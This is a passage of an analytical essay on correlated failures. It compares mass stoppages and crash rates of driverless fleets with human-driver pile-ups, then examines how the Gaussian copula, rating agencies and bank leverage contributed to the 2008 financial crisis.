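Some evidence suggests that such measures work. On the Virginia road, average speeds in low visibility and crash rates both fell after the state introduced variable limits, although the NTSB cites only 11 months of results. The Federal Highway Administration reports that fog-related crashes on part of Interstate 75 in Tennessee fell from more than 200 between 1973 and 1993 to one between 1994 and 2002, after the state installed a system to detect fog and warn drivers. Some improvement was likely anyway, because officials probably chose that road for its bad record, but that can't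 fully explain a fall from about ten crashes a year to one in nine years.

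## Are driverless fleets more prone to mass failure than human drivers?

Per mile driven, driverless fleets have failed in large numbers far more often than human drivers have. Most of the driverless cars stopped, while the human drivers crashed, and only the crashes have led to reported deaths. The table compares the main cases. "Missing" marks a number that the main published accounts do not give.

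| Event | Vehicles that failed | Vehicles exposed | Deaths and injuries | Duration | Weakness removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | At least 63 that people had to retrieve; total missing | 829 driverless cars | None reported | Service out until the next afternoon; length of stops missing | Waymo changed the software; result unknown |
| Wuhan stoppage, March 2026 | 100 or more | "Hundreds"; exact number missing | None, according to police | Nearly two hours for some passengers; service out for about four months | Unknown |
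| San Francisco flood, November 2026 | At least 5 | Missing | None reported | Service back the next day | No |
| Fort Worth ice, February 2021 | 130 | Missing | 6 killed, 36 taken to hospital | At least 20 minutes of collisions | Unknown |
| Louisiana fog, October 2023 | At least 168 | Missing | 7 killed, 63 injured | Missing | Unknown |

The San Francisco blackout is the only one of these events for which we know how many driverless cars were in the area. People had to retrieve at least 8% of them. A much larger share probably stood still for two minutes or more, but Waymo published the number of long stops, not the number of cars that made them. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) gives the size of Baidu's fleet in the city only as "hundreds", so the 100 cars that stopped could have been half of it or a much smaller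 part. For the pile-ups, we don't know how many drivers got across the ice or through the fog before the first crashes. The fairest test would compare both kinds of driver in the same event, but nobody seems to have counted the human drivers who blocked San Francisco's dark junctions on the evening of the blackout.

Rates per mile are easier to compare. In 271 million driverless miles, Waymo had one stoppage that almost certainly involved more than 100 cars. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo. Even if they had ten pile-ups of more than 100 vehicles a year, that would be one per 320 billion miles, a rate about 1,200 times lower. One event is weak evidence for a rate, and this count leaves out snowstorms that strand hundreds of human drivers. Still, there is good reason to expect a large gap, because a pile-up can only involve vehicles that reach the same stretch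 of road, while a fault in a fleet's support can stop cars all over a city.

The human failures were much deadlier. About four or five people died for every 100 vehicles that crashed at Fort Worth and in Louisiana. But these were exceptionally bad pile-ups on fast roads, while most of Waymo's stalled cars were on city streets. No injuries were reported in San Francisco, but the city's transport agency, SFMTA, told state regulators that its records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency response.

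### Ordinary crashes

Most road injuries happen in ordinary crashes, and Waymo has far fewer of those than human drivers do. The newest comparison, from Waymo, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer crashes) |
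| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer) |

The benchmark uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

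In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They read the accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Part of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from carrying fewer people, since 31 of the 64 cars were empty.

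The gap between driverless and human crash rates depends on which human drivers and which crashes researchers count. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Both figures can be right, because they cover different sets of crashes and because IIHS used human drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use.

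Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car. They think the comparison with human drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims can partly test this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people in the latest generation of cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo took part in the study.

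Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human ride-hailing drivers. They judged that the Waymo cars had caused five crashes in 1.24 million miles in San Francisco, or one per 248,000 miles, and estimated one per 31,000 miles for the human drivers. Five crashes are too few for a precise rate, and the researchers concluded only that the cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers.

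*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) was an early attempt to compare automated and human driving by matching accidents that happened in similar circumstances. Accidents involving automated cars were less likely in most of the matched scenarios, but more likely at dawn and dusk and during turns. The method doesn't account for the miles driven in each condition. If automated cars did more of their driving at dusk, they would have more of their accidents then, even if dusk was no more dangerous for them.

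Later studies have overcome some of these limits. Waymo and Teoh's group used mileage, so they could calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looks only at cars operating without a driver and separates turns across oncoming traffic from other turns, but it too compares types of crash only among crashes that happened. None of these studies estimates how often many cars fail together.

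### What the averages leave out

Fleets withdraw in severe weather, so injuries in storms count only against human drivers. This makes the fleets look slightly better. According to the Federal Highway Administration, 12% of American crashes happen in bad weather. If we removed 12% of the crashes from Waymo's human benchmark but kept all the miles, Waymo's cars would have about 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, instead of 82%. This probably overcorrects, because Waymo's cars do drive in some bad weather.

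The bigger problem is that withdrawal leaves little evidence about the conditions most likely to make a whole fleet fail. Teoh and colleagues found that 3% of Waymo's crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by weather, we can't tell whether the cars handled rain well or seldom drove in it. Waymo says its comparison with human drivers includes no appreciable snowfall for either group. It opened a service in Denver in September 2026, but was still testing its cars in snow by late November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where a hundred stopped cars would be most dangerous.

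The margins of error on Waymo's crash rate also don't cover mass failures, such as hundreds of cars crashing in one morning. Waymo calculates them from a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently and at a steady rate, so they allow only for chance variation in the number of ordinary crashes. A weakness that could cause a mass failure would not affect the fleet's crash rate until the failure happened.

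Crash statistics also omit most of the harm from a stoppage. Waymo's figures cover the period of the blackout, but a car that blocks an ambulance adds nothing to them unless another vehicle hits it. If two other cars collide while avoiding a stopped Waymo, the comparison excludes that crash too. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such dashboards can act as public relations, playing down rare cases and traffic jams. His criticism is fair for traffic jams, but the company's figures are still good evidence about ordinary crashes.

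### The case that fleets are worse

People worry that driverless fleets are prone to mass failure because all the cars in a fleet share a software version and a support centre, and may stop in traffic when they need help.

The flood recall is the clearest example of a weakness in shared software, since all 3,791 cars had the same defect and no group of human drivers is that uniform. But the cars encountered floods a few at a time, so only a few failed on any one day. The driving software has not clearly caused either mass stoppage. In San Francisco it mostly handled the junctions where the traffic lights were out correctly, and in Wuhan the reported fault was in the cloud system.

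The argument about shared support has better evidence. Waymo's cars queued for answers from its staff, and passengers in Wuhan struggled to reach Baidu. Human drivers don't need permission to cross a junction when its traffic lights are out, so they don't queue for it. But they do depend on other shared services, such as the company that failed to find and treat the ice at Fort Worth.

On ordinary days, stopping in traffic does not seem to cause extra collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, although the uncertainty ranges from 65% less often to 3% more often. In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear crashes with injuries are 48% below the human benchmark, a much smaller reduction than the 96% at intersections. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a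 motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

Stopping does more harm when many cars do it at once. The stopped cars can block emergency crews, as in San Francisco, or stand in fast traffic, as in Wuhan. A jam can also disable more cars. In *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, Clark (2026) describes how about a dozen got stuck in holiday traffic and some ran out of battery.

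### The case that fleets are better

A fleet operator can slow or withdraw all its cars at once, which no authority can do with human drivers. In Fort Worth, electronic signs warned of ice, but many drivers still went too fast. An operator that knew about the ice could have slowed its cars or closed the route to them.

This advantage depends on warning. Waymo withdrew its cars before the Thanksgiving storms, but during the blackout it suspended the service only after cars had begun to wait at dark junctions. Some then had to cross more dark junctions to return to the depot. A forecast is not always enough, since cars got stuck on 18 November although Waymo had expected the storm. An earthquake would give almost no warning, and Koopman told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what would happen in one.

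A software correction can also reach every car in a fleet. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said it would update the software across its fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Human drivers are harder to correct as a group, and they seem to have to relearn how to drive in snow each winter.

Yet rapid distribution helps only when the operator knows what to change. Waymo imposed restrictions promptly after the San Antonio accident, but its cars still had trouble with floods. Some changes to roads, such as Tennessee's fog-warning system, have worked well for human drivers. These changes protect everyone who passes, whether or not they have learned about the hazard, but only where officials install them.

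A faulty update could reach every car just as quickly. No known mass failure of a driverless fleet began with one, but the A320 recall shows how widely a suspect software version can spread before anyone notices the problem.

### When the whole fleet stays off the road

Withdrawing a driverless fleet from service is a correlated failure of transport, even though it prevents crashes. Suppose 1,000 private cars are each out of use on five days a year, at different times. On a typical day, about 14 are unavailable, and their owners can probably borrow another car or take a taxi. If an operator withdraws a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis on five days a year, each car is available just as often as a private car, but on those days all 1,000 are missing.

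Other transport may fail at the same time as a driverless fleet. Axios reported that the Bay Area's regional trains and the city's light rail also had to reduce service during the San Francisco blackout. When a fleet suspends service in a storm, some passengers will stay at home, but others will drive or find a human driver and take the risk that the fleet avoided.

Pausing service was probably still the right choice in November. The Los Angeles Times quotes Waymo as saying the pause would help "keep transit corridors clear" for emergency crews. A pause inconveniences passengers, but a taxi stuck in a flood can also block a fire engine. Pausing also gives up little of the fleet's safety benefit. If human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city, about 1.4 of those injuries would occur on five average days, or about four if the risk on those days is three times as high.

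### How bad would a mass failure have to be?

Suppose that human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city, and a driverless fleet doing the same driving would injure 20. These figures are close to the 82% reduction that Waymo reports. The fleet prevents 80 injuries a year, or 800 in ten years. A mass failure that happens once in ten years must therefore injure 800 people to cancel the gain. In general:

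break-even injuries = years between failures × (annual human injuries − annual fleet injuries)

The break-even number would be 80 if the failure happened every year and 4,000 if it happened once in 50 years. We don't know how often to expect such a failure, so the result is no more reliable than the guess about its frequency.

A failure that happened once in ten years would have to cause about 1.5 injury crashes for every car in Waymo's fleet to cancel out the fleet's safety advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Waymo's total mileage as 170.7 million at the end of 2025, and by the end of June 2026 it had reached 271.3 million. With about 4,000 cars, that is roughly 50,000 miles per car per year. At Waymo's reported rates, each car has about 1.5 fewer injury crashes in ten years than human drivers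 would have over the same distance.

Even the Louisiana pile-up, with 70 people killed or injured among 168 vehicles, had only about 0.4 casualties per vehicle. If every car in the fleet crashed on the same day at that casualty rate, the harm would cancel a little over a quarter of the gain. The calculation is rough because it compares injured people with injury crashes.

The margin is narrower for severe harm. By Waymo's figures, each car avoids about 0.1 crashes with a serious injury or death over ten years. The Louisiana crash killed about 0.04 people per vehicle, so deaths at that rate would cancel around 40% of the benefit, and serious injuries could cancel much of the rest. But that would require every car to crash as badly as those in Louisiana did. Any severe harm from a stoppage like the one in San Francisco would have to come mainly from delays to ambulances and fire engines, which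 is the harm we know least about.

### Why one large event may count for more

There are good reasons to weigh 800 injuries on one day more heavily than 800 spread over ten years. Spread evenly, they amount to one injury every four or five days, which hospitals can handle routinely. If 800 people are injured on the same day, some will wait too long for an ambulance or a surgeon, and more will die.

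We can express this by counting an event that injures N people as Nᵃ, where a is greater than 1. The 800 separate injuries that the fleet prevents still count as 800. If a is 1.2, a single event that injures about 263 people cancels them out, and if a is 1.5, about 86 injuries are enough. The result depends heavily on a, and people can reasonably disagree about its value.

The objection to a high value of a is that a person hurt alone suffers as much as one hurt alongside hundreds of others. If a is 1.5, a city would reject a fleet that prevented 800 separate injuries but injured 100 people in one failure, so 700 more people would be hurt. Extra weight is easier to justify for the strain on hospitals than for the shock of a large disaster.

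People may also care who is responsible. A driver can reduce their own risk by slowing down, whereas a passenger in a driverless car has to trust the company. A mass failure is also evidence of a weakness that could cause another, so it may be reasonable to suspend a fleet until the operator finds the cause.

The public and regulators can react strongly even to a single crash. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash in 2018 and another in 2023 reduced public confidence and shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. A long ban could do more harm than the failure that led to it. If a fleet failure injured 50 people in the example city, and the city then banned driverless cars for three years, human drivers would injure 240 more people during the ban than the fleet would have in normal operation.

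## Did reliance on a shared pricing model cause the 2008 financial crisis?

Before 2008, banks and credit rating agencies, the companies that grade the safety of debt, used closely related models to estimate how many loans in a pool would default together. When house prices fell across the United States, losses on mortgages brought the global banking system close to collapse. In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed the Gaussian copula, the formula at the centre of these models.

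The Gaussian copula gives the probability that many borrowers will default together. Rating agencies used it on the mortgage securities that did the most damage to banks. People often confuse it with the more famous Black–Scholes formula, which gives the price of an option, a right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price.

### What Black–Scholes does

Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published their theory of options in 1973. They priced an option by working out what it would cost to copy its payoff.

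Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow. An option to buy it tomorrow for $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by buying half a share for $50, using $5 of their own money and $45 borrowed. If the share rises, the half is worth $55, which leaves $10 after the trader repays the loan. If it falls, the half is worth $45 and nothing is left. Because the trader put in $5, the option should also cost $5. At any other price, traders could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference without risk. The option's price therefore doesn't depend on how likely the share is to rise.

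Black–Scholes repeats this reasoning over ever shorter steps of time:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the price of the option, S the share price, K the fixed price at which the owner may buy, T the time left in years, r the interest rate and σ the share's volatility. N(d) is the probability that a variable following the standard bell curve falls below d. With no interest and a volatility of 20%, a one-year option to buy a $100 share for $100 is worth about $7.97.

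The formula does not deal with borrowers or defaults. Hedging based on it did contribute to the stock market crash of 1987, but that was a different failure from the 2008 crisis.

### Pooling and slicing loans

A bank can pool thousands of its loans and sell them to a separate company, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. The investors then receive the borrowers' repayments. Issuers divide the claims on the pool into slices, or *tranches*, that take losses in a fixed order, so some investors bear more risk than others. The slices are called mortgage-backed securities when the pool contains mortgages. If the pool contains bonds or slices of other pools, the arrangement is a collateralized debt obligation (CDO).

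*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The junior slice takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior slice fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the junior slice fails 19% of the time and the senior slice 1% of the time, which makes the senior slice much safer than either bond.

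The senior slice is like a pair of pumps of which only one has to work, and it has the same weakness. If the two defaults have correlation ρ, the formula is:

P(both default) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 raises the senior slice's chance of failure from 1% to 2.8%. With a correlation of 1, the chance is 10%, so slicing does not reduce the risk.

Larger pools yield more safe securities. With three independent bonds and three slices, the slices have failure chances of 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two of the three are safer than the original bonds. Issuers can also combine the riskier slices of several pools and slice them again. If two junior slices from separate pairs of bonds go into a new pool, its senior slice has a 3.6% chance of failing, again assuming independence.

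These methods produced an enormous supply of securities rated AAA, the top rating. Coval and colleagues cite Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies, as reporting that about 60% of the world's sliced securities were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Many investors could buy only highly rated debt, so the rating largely determined who could buy a slice.

### The Gaussian copula

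Rating a slice requires an estimate of how likely it is that many borrowers will default at once. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the standard method to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who developed it for corporate loans between 1987 and 1991. The bank J.P. Morgan used the same mathematics in its CreditMetrics software in 1997. David X. Li, the mathematician whom Salmon singled out, then added *copula functions*, which combine separate probabilities into a joint one. Actuaries had used them to price pensions for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. Li treated companies' defaults in a similar way, so the model covered when each company would default as well as whether it would.

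In the simplest version, each borrower i has a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is a factor that all the borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the borrower's default probability p. For p = 5%, the threshold is −1.645. ρ is the correlation between two borrowers' scores. The two-bond formula used the correlation between the defaults themselves, which is lower.

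For a given state of the economy, only private luck varies, so defaults are independent and each has the probability:

p(M) = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)]

N⁻¹ is the reverse of N and turns a probability back into a point on the bell curve. In a very large pool, good and bad private luck cancel out, and the share of borrowers who default is almost exactly p(M). Vasicek used this to derive the chance that the share exceeds any level x:

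P(share > x) = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x)) / √ρ]

Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs has the same structure, with hard inputs in place of bad economies.

The table applies these formulas to a large pool of loans that each have a 5% chance of default over five years.

| Correlation ρ | Share defaulting in an ordinary economy (M = 0) | Share defaulting in a bad one (M = −2) | Chance that more than 15% default |
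|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 20% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 9.9% |

The average share of defaults is 5% in every row. Coval and colleagues reproduce the historical default rates that Fitch used for each rating. By those rates, a slice that loses money only if more than 15% of the loans default would deserve an AA rating if the correlation were 0.05. At 0.1 it would deserve only BBB, near the bottom of the range that cautious investors accept, and at 0.2 or above it would fall below that range. An analyst who mistook a correlation of 0.1 for 0.05 would therefore rate a risky slice as very safe.

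Such a mistake is hard to detect from past defaults. In an ordinary economy, the pool with the highest correlation has the fewest defaults, so an analyst with data only from ordinary years might think it is the safest of the four.

Errors in the default probability can do as much harm. If the correlation is 0.05 but each loan has a 10% chance of default instead of 5%, the chance that more than 15% of the loans default rises from 0.2% to 11%. Raising the correlation tenfold has a slightly smaller effect. Salmon's criticism focuses on how the formula handles correlation, but an analyst who modeled correlation perfectly and underestimated how many homeowners would default would still have badly misjudged the risk.

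### How slicing twice magnifies errors

Coval and colleagues tested how errors grow by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and would repay half its value if it defaulted. In each pool, a junior slice took losses up to 6%, a middle slice took losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior slice took the rest. They then combined the 40 middle slices into a new pool and sliced it in the same proportions. Finally, they raised the bonds' default probability to see which slices would keep their ratings.

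| Default probability of each bond | Middle slice | Senior slice | Middle slice of the new pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | BBB | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB |
| 10% | CCC | A | Too risky for any rating |

When the default probability doubled, the original senior slices' rating fell, but their expected payoff dropped by only 0.01%. The middle slice of the new pool lost half its expected payoff. Both had begun with a AAA rating, so an investor who looked only at the ratings could not have told them apart.

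Raising the correlation setting from 0.20 to 0.40 also cut the rating of the new pool's middle slice from AAA to B. The default rates that Coval and colleagues report match the one-factor formula only if this setting is √ρ, the weight on the shared factor, rather than the ρ used in the earlier table. On that reading, ρ rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

Slicing twice was common in the mortgage market. CDOs built from the riskier slices of mortgage-backed securities grew from a small part of the market into an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. The mortgages were often *subprime*, meaning the borrowers had poor credit records. Coval and colleagues describe an index of 20 BBB-rated slices of subprime pools from early 2007 that fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5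 cents by August 2008.

Their simulation understated the risk in one respect, because it treated the 40 pools as independent. The one-factor formula implies a much greater risk when pools share a factor M, such as national house prices. In a large pool, the risks specific to each loan average out, so a slice fails whenever M falls below a certain level. Similar slices of other large pools fail at the same level, so their failures have a correlation of 1, even if the original loans depend only weakly on M.

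Rating agencies used a far lower figure. MacKenzie and Spears report that when Standard & Poor's introduced its CDO model in 2001, it set the correlation between mortgage securities of the same type at 0.3, the same as for companies in one industry. Suppose each mortgage slice has a 5.4% chance of failing, as in the earlier table with ρ = 0.2, and a CDO's senior slice loses money only if more than half the mortgage slices fail. At a correlation of 0.3, the senior slice has about a 0.17% chance of losing money. If the mortgage slices can only fail together, the chance is 5.4%, about 32 times as high.

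Real pools were less uniform than this, because they differed in region, lender and type of loan. But the calculation shows that the worst mistake was in how analysts applied the copula, not in the formula itself. An analyst who had applied it to all the underlying mortgages at once would have seen the slices failing together. At the agencies, one group rated the mortgage securities and another rated the CDOs, and the second group treated the mortgage securities much like corporate bonds.

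### Mortgage data from good years

The estimates of default probability also shared a weakness. Records of subprime securities began only in the 1990s and covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession. They included no nationwide fall in house prices, just as the training data for one of the weather models that Sun and colleagues tested did not include the strongest cyclones.

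Some analysts' models assumed that house prices would keep rising. Coval and colleagues quote Robert Rodriguez, head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, describing a conference call with the rating agency Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff said their model had house prices rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. The damage might then reach slices rated AA or AAA. This is a customer's recollection, but he gave it in June 2007, before the worst losses. Moody's, another of the main agencies, included falling prices among the 1,250 scenarios in its mortgage model. But according to the FCIC, prices rose by about 4% a year on average across those scenarios, and the model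 gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall.

A longer record would not have fixed every problem with the models, because lenders changed their behaviour. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure or a large expense is coming. Investors who buy the loan see only reported figures, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to collect unreported information and more reason to approve anyone whose reported figures looked good.

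A borrower in 1998 and one with the same credit score in 2006 were not equally likely to repay. Rajan and colleagues found that a default model fitted to years when lenders sold fewer loans predicted too few defaults in later years, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Uday Rajan says a basic reason the models failed was that they didn't account for lenders' weaker incentive to gather this information.

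This shared weakness differs from a missing storm, because modelling cyclones doesn't change how they behave. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because mortgage default models have also failed in periods when lenders sold hardly any loans to private investors.

The agencies were at least partly aware of the change. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the chief executive of Moody's told the Senate that his company had been commenting on looser lending standards and escalating house prices since 2003. He offered this as a defence, but it also suggests that Moody's knew of a problem that its ratings did not adequately reflect.

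### Did bankers believe the model?

The best evidence that bankers did not blindly trust the copula comes from MacKenzie and Spears (2014), *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*. This evidence makes it harder to explain the crisis simply as too much faith in a formula. The paper draws on 114 interviews with people in the market, including 29 with "quants", the specialists who build financial models.

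Eight of the interviews with quants took place before the crisis, so hindsight could not have influenced them. In five of them, the quant gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth defended it only with reservations. One called it "fundamentally flawed". If the model were right, a single correlation would account for the prices of all the slices of a pool, but traders always had to use a higher correlation for the safest slices. Critics also knew that the model tended to underestimate extreme events.

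Quants kept using the standard model because their colleagues and competitors did. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted to count the expected profit immediately, since it would raise that year's bonus. Accountants and auditors would accept the estimate if it came from the standard model. Risk managers used the same model to check whether a trader had offset the risks of a deal. A data company ran a monthly exercise in which banks priced the same hypothetical CDOs and learned how far their prices were from the average. A quant who used a better model would have produced prices that looked wrong and hedges that might lose money for years, because everyone else was still trading on the old one.

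J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version of the copula that became standard in 2004 and 2005. The bank did not adopt it for its own valuations until about a year later, and only because everyone else had. A monoculture can evidently form even when many of the firms in it dislike the shared model.

An episode in May 2005 showed the danger on a small scale. Many hedge funds had sold insurance against losses on the riskiest slices of corporate debt and bought insurance on the middle slices. When Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk, one large fund apparently decided to close its position. This moved prices against the other funds, which then tried to close theirs. Several funds and some banks lost heavily, but the banking system survived. On some days the standard model could not reproduce market prices at all. One banker told the *Financial Times* that people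 had thought the models almost infallible. A quant whom MacKenzie interviewed disagreed, saying that no trader was stupid enough to think the position was safe if correlations changed. Either way, the funds lost money because they held the same trade.

The quants' scepticism is weaker evidence about the mortgage market, because most of them worked in other parts of their banks, mainly on corporate debt. Losses there of around $1 billion were serious but did not destroy a bank. MacKenzie and Spears put the loss needed to destroy a global bank at $20 billion to $50 billion. Losses on that scale came from mortgage CDOs: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

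Other departments often handled mortgage CDOs, and most modelled them much less. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed these CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare. The firm had no model of its own and had relied on the agencies' ratings.

The strongest argument against blaming the formula itself is that banks and rating agencies applied the Gaussian copula to both corporate and mortgage CDOs, but only the mortgage CDOs produced losses large enough to threaten the biggest firms. The comparison is imperfect because mortgages suffered a much worse shock than corporate debt did, and a deeper recession might have exposed flaws in the corporate models as well.

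### Ratings more generous than the model

The agencies did not always follow their models either. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by a top agency. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

In an earlier draft, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) report that the agency adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The CDOs that did worst under the model received the largest increases. In the bottom fifth, 42.6% of the average CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency made almost no adjustment. Features such as insurance or an experienced manager did not explain the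 pattern.

The model was at least informative, because CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. Accounting for both problems, they concluded that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

This shifts much of the blame from the model to the people who overrode it, but following the model strictly would not have made mortgage CDOs safe. Large slices would still have qualified for AAA ratings, and the model's assumptions about mortgages came from the same good years.

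Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the department that rated new CDOs at one agency made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards. Under the monitoring department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA slice that failed a key test.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them, although investors had paid extra for the second opinion. The agencies competed for the same customers, and when one used more lenient assumptions, the other would make its ratings more generous. Separately written programs may also share mistakes, but not because of this kind of commercial pressure.

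Issuers paid for the ratings. Coval and colleagues report that rating sliced securities brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, compared with 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. They also quote an internal message in which an analyst at one agency said of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it", while worrying that the agency's model missed half the deal's risk.

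Relying on a few well-known models made ratings easier to manipulate. Issuers could download Standard & Poor's software and check a CDO's rating before asking for it. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still earn large AAA slices. High yields usually mean high risk, so these programs in effect searched for risks that the rating models missed. An ordinary shared fault does harm only when something happens to trigger it, but here people looked for the fault and built securities around it. Many issuers would therefore have ended up with the same hidden risk even if they never spoke to one another.

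### Debt and short-term funding

Overrated securities make investors poorer, but they do not necessarily bring down banks. Several of the largest firms were in danger because they had kept many of these securities and had little capital to absorb a loss.

In theory, slicing should have spread mortgage risk across the world, but the FCIC found that the firms arranging CDOs increasingly kept the senior slices themselves, while other CDOs bought the middle slices. Senior executives at Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS apparently did not accept, or perhaps even understand, the risk of what they were creating. Coval and colleagues explain that international rules made AAA securities more attractive to banks by requiring only half as much capital against them as against other investment-grade securities. An inflated rating therefore let a bank buy twice as much of a security for the same capital.

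According to the FCIC, the investment bank Bear Stearns, for example, had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities at the end of 2007, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. It was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. A firm funded this way can fail before anyone knows its final losses, because lenders who only suspect trouble can refuse to renew their loans the next morning. Griffin and Tang's draft cites research that describes a panic of this kind in the "shadow banking system", a network of lenders outside ordinary banking, after mortgage CDOs had begun to deteriorate.

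The FCIC concluded that the crisis was the result of human action and inaction, "not of Mother Nature or ...". It cited ignored warning signs, including the rapid growth in risky lending and the unsustainable rise in house prices. The FCIC was right to hold people responsible, since they chose the models, the data and the amount of debt. But it separated people from models too sharply, because model-based ratings helped determine which securities investors could buy and how much banks could borrow against them.

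### Cause, amplifier or excuse?

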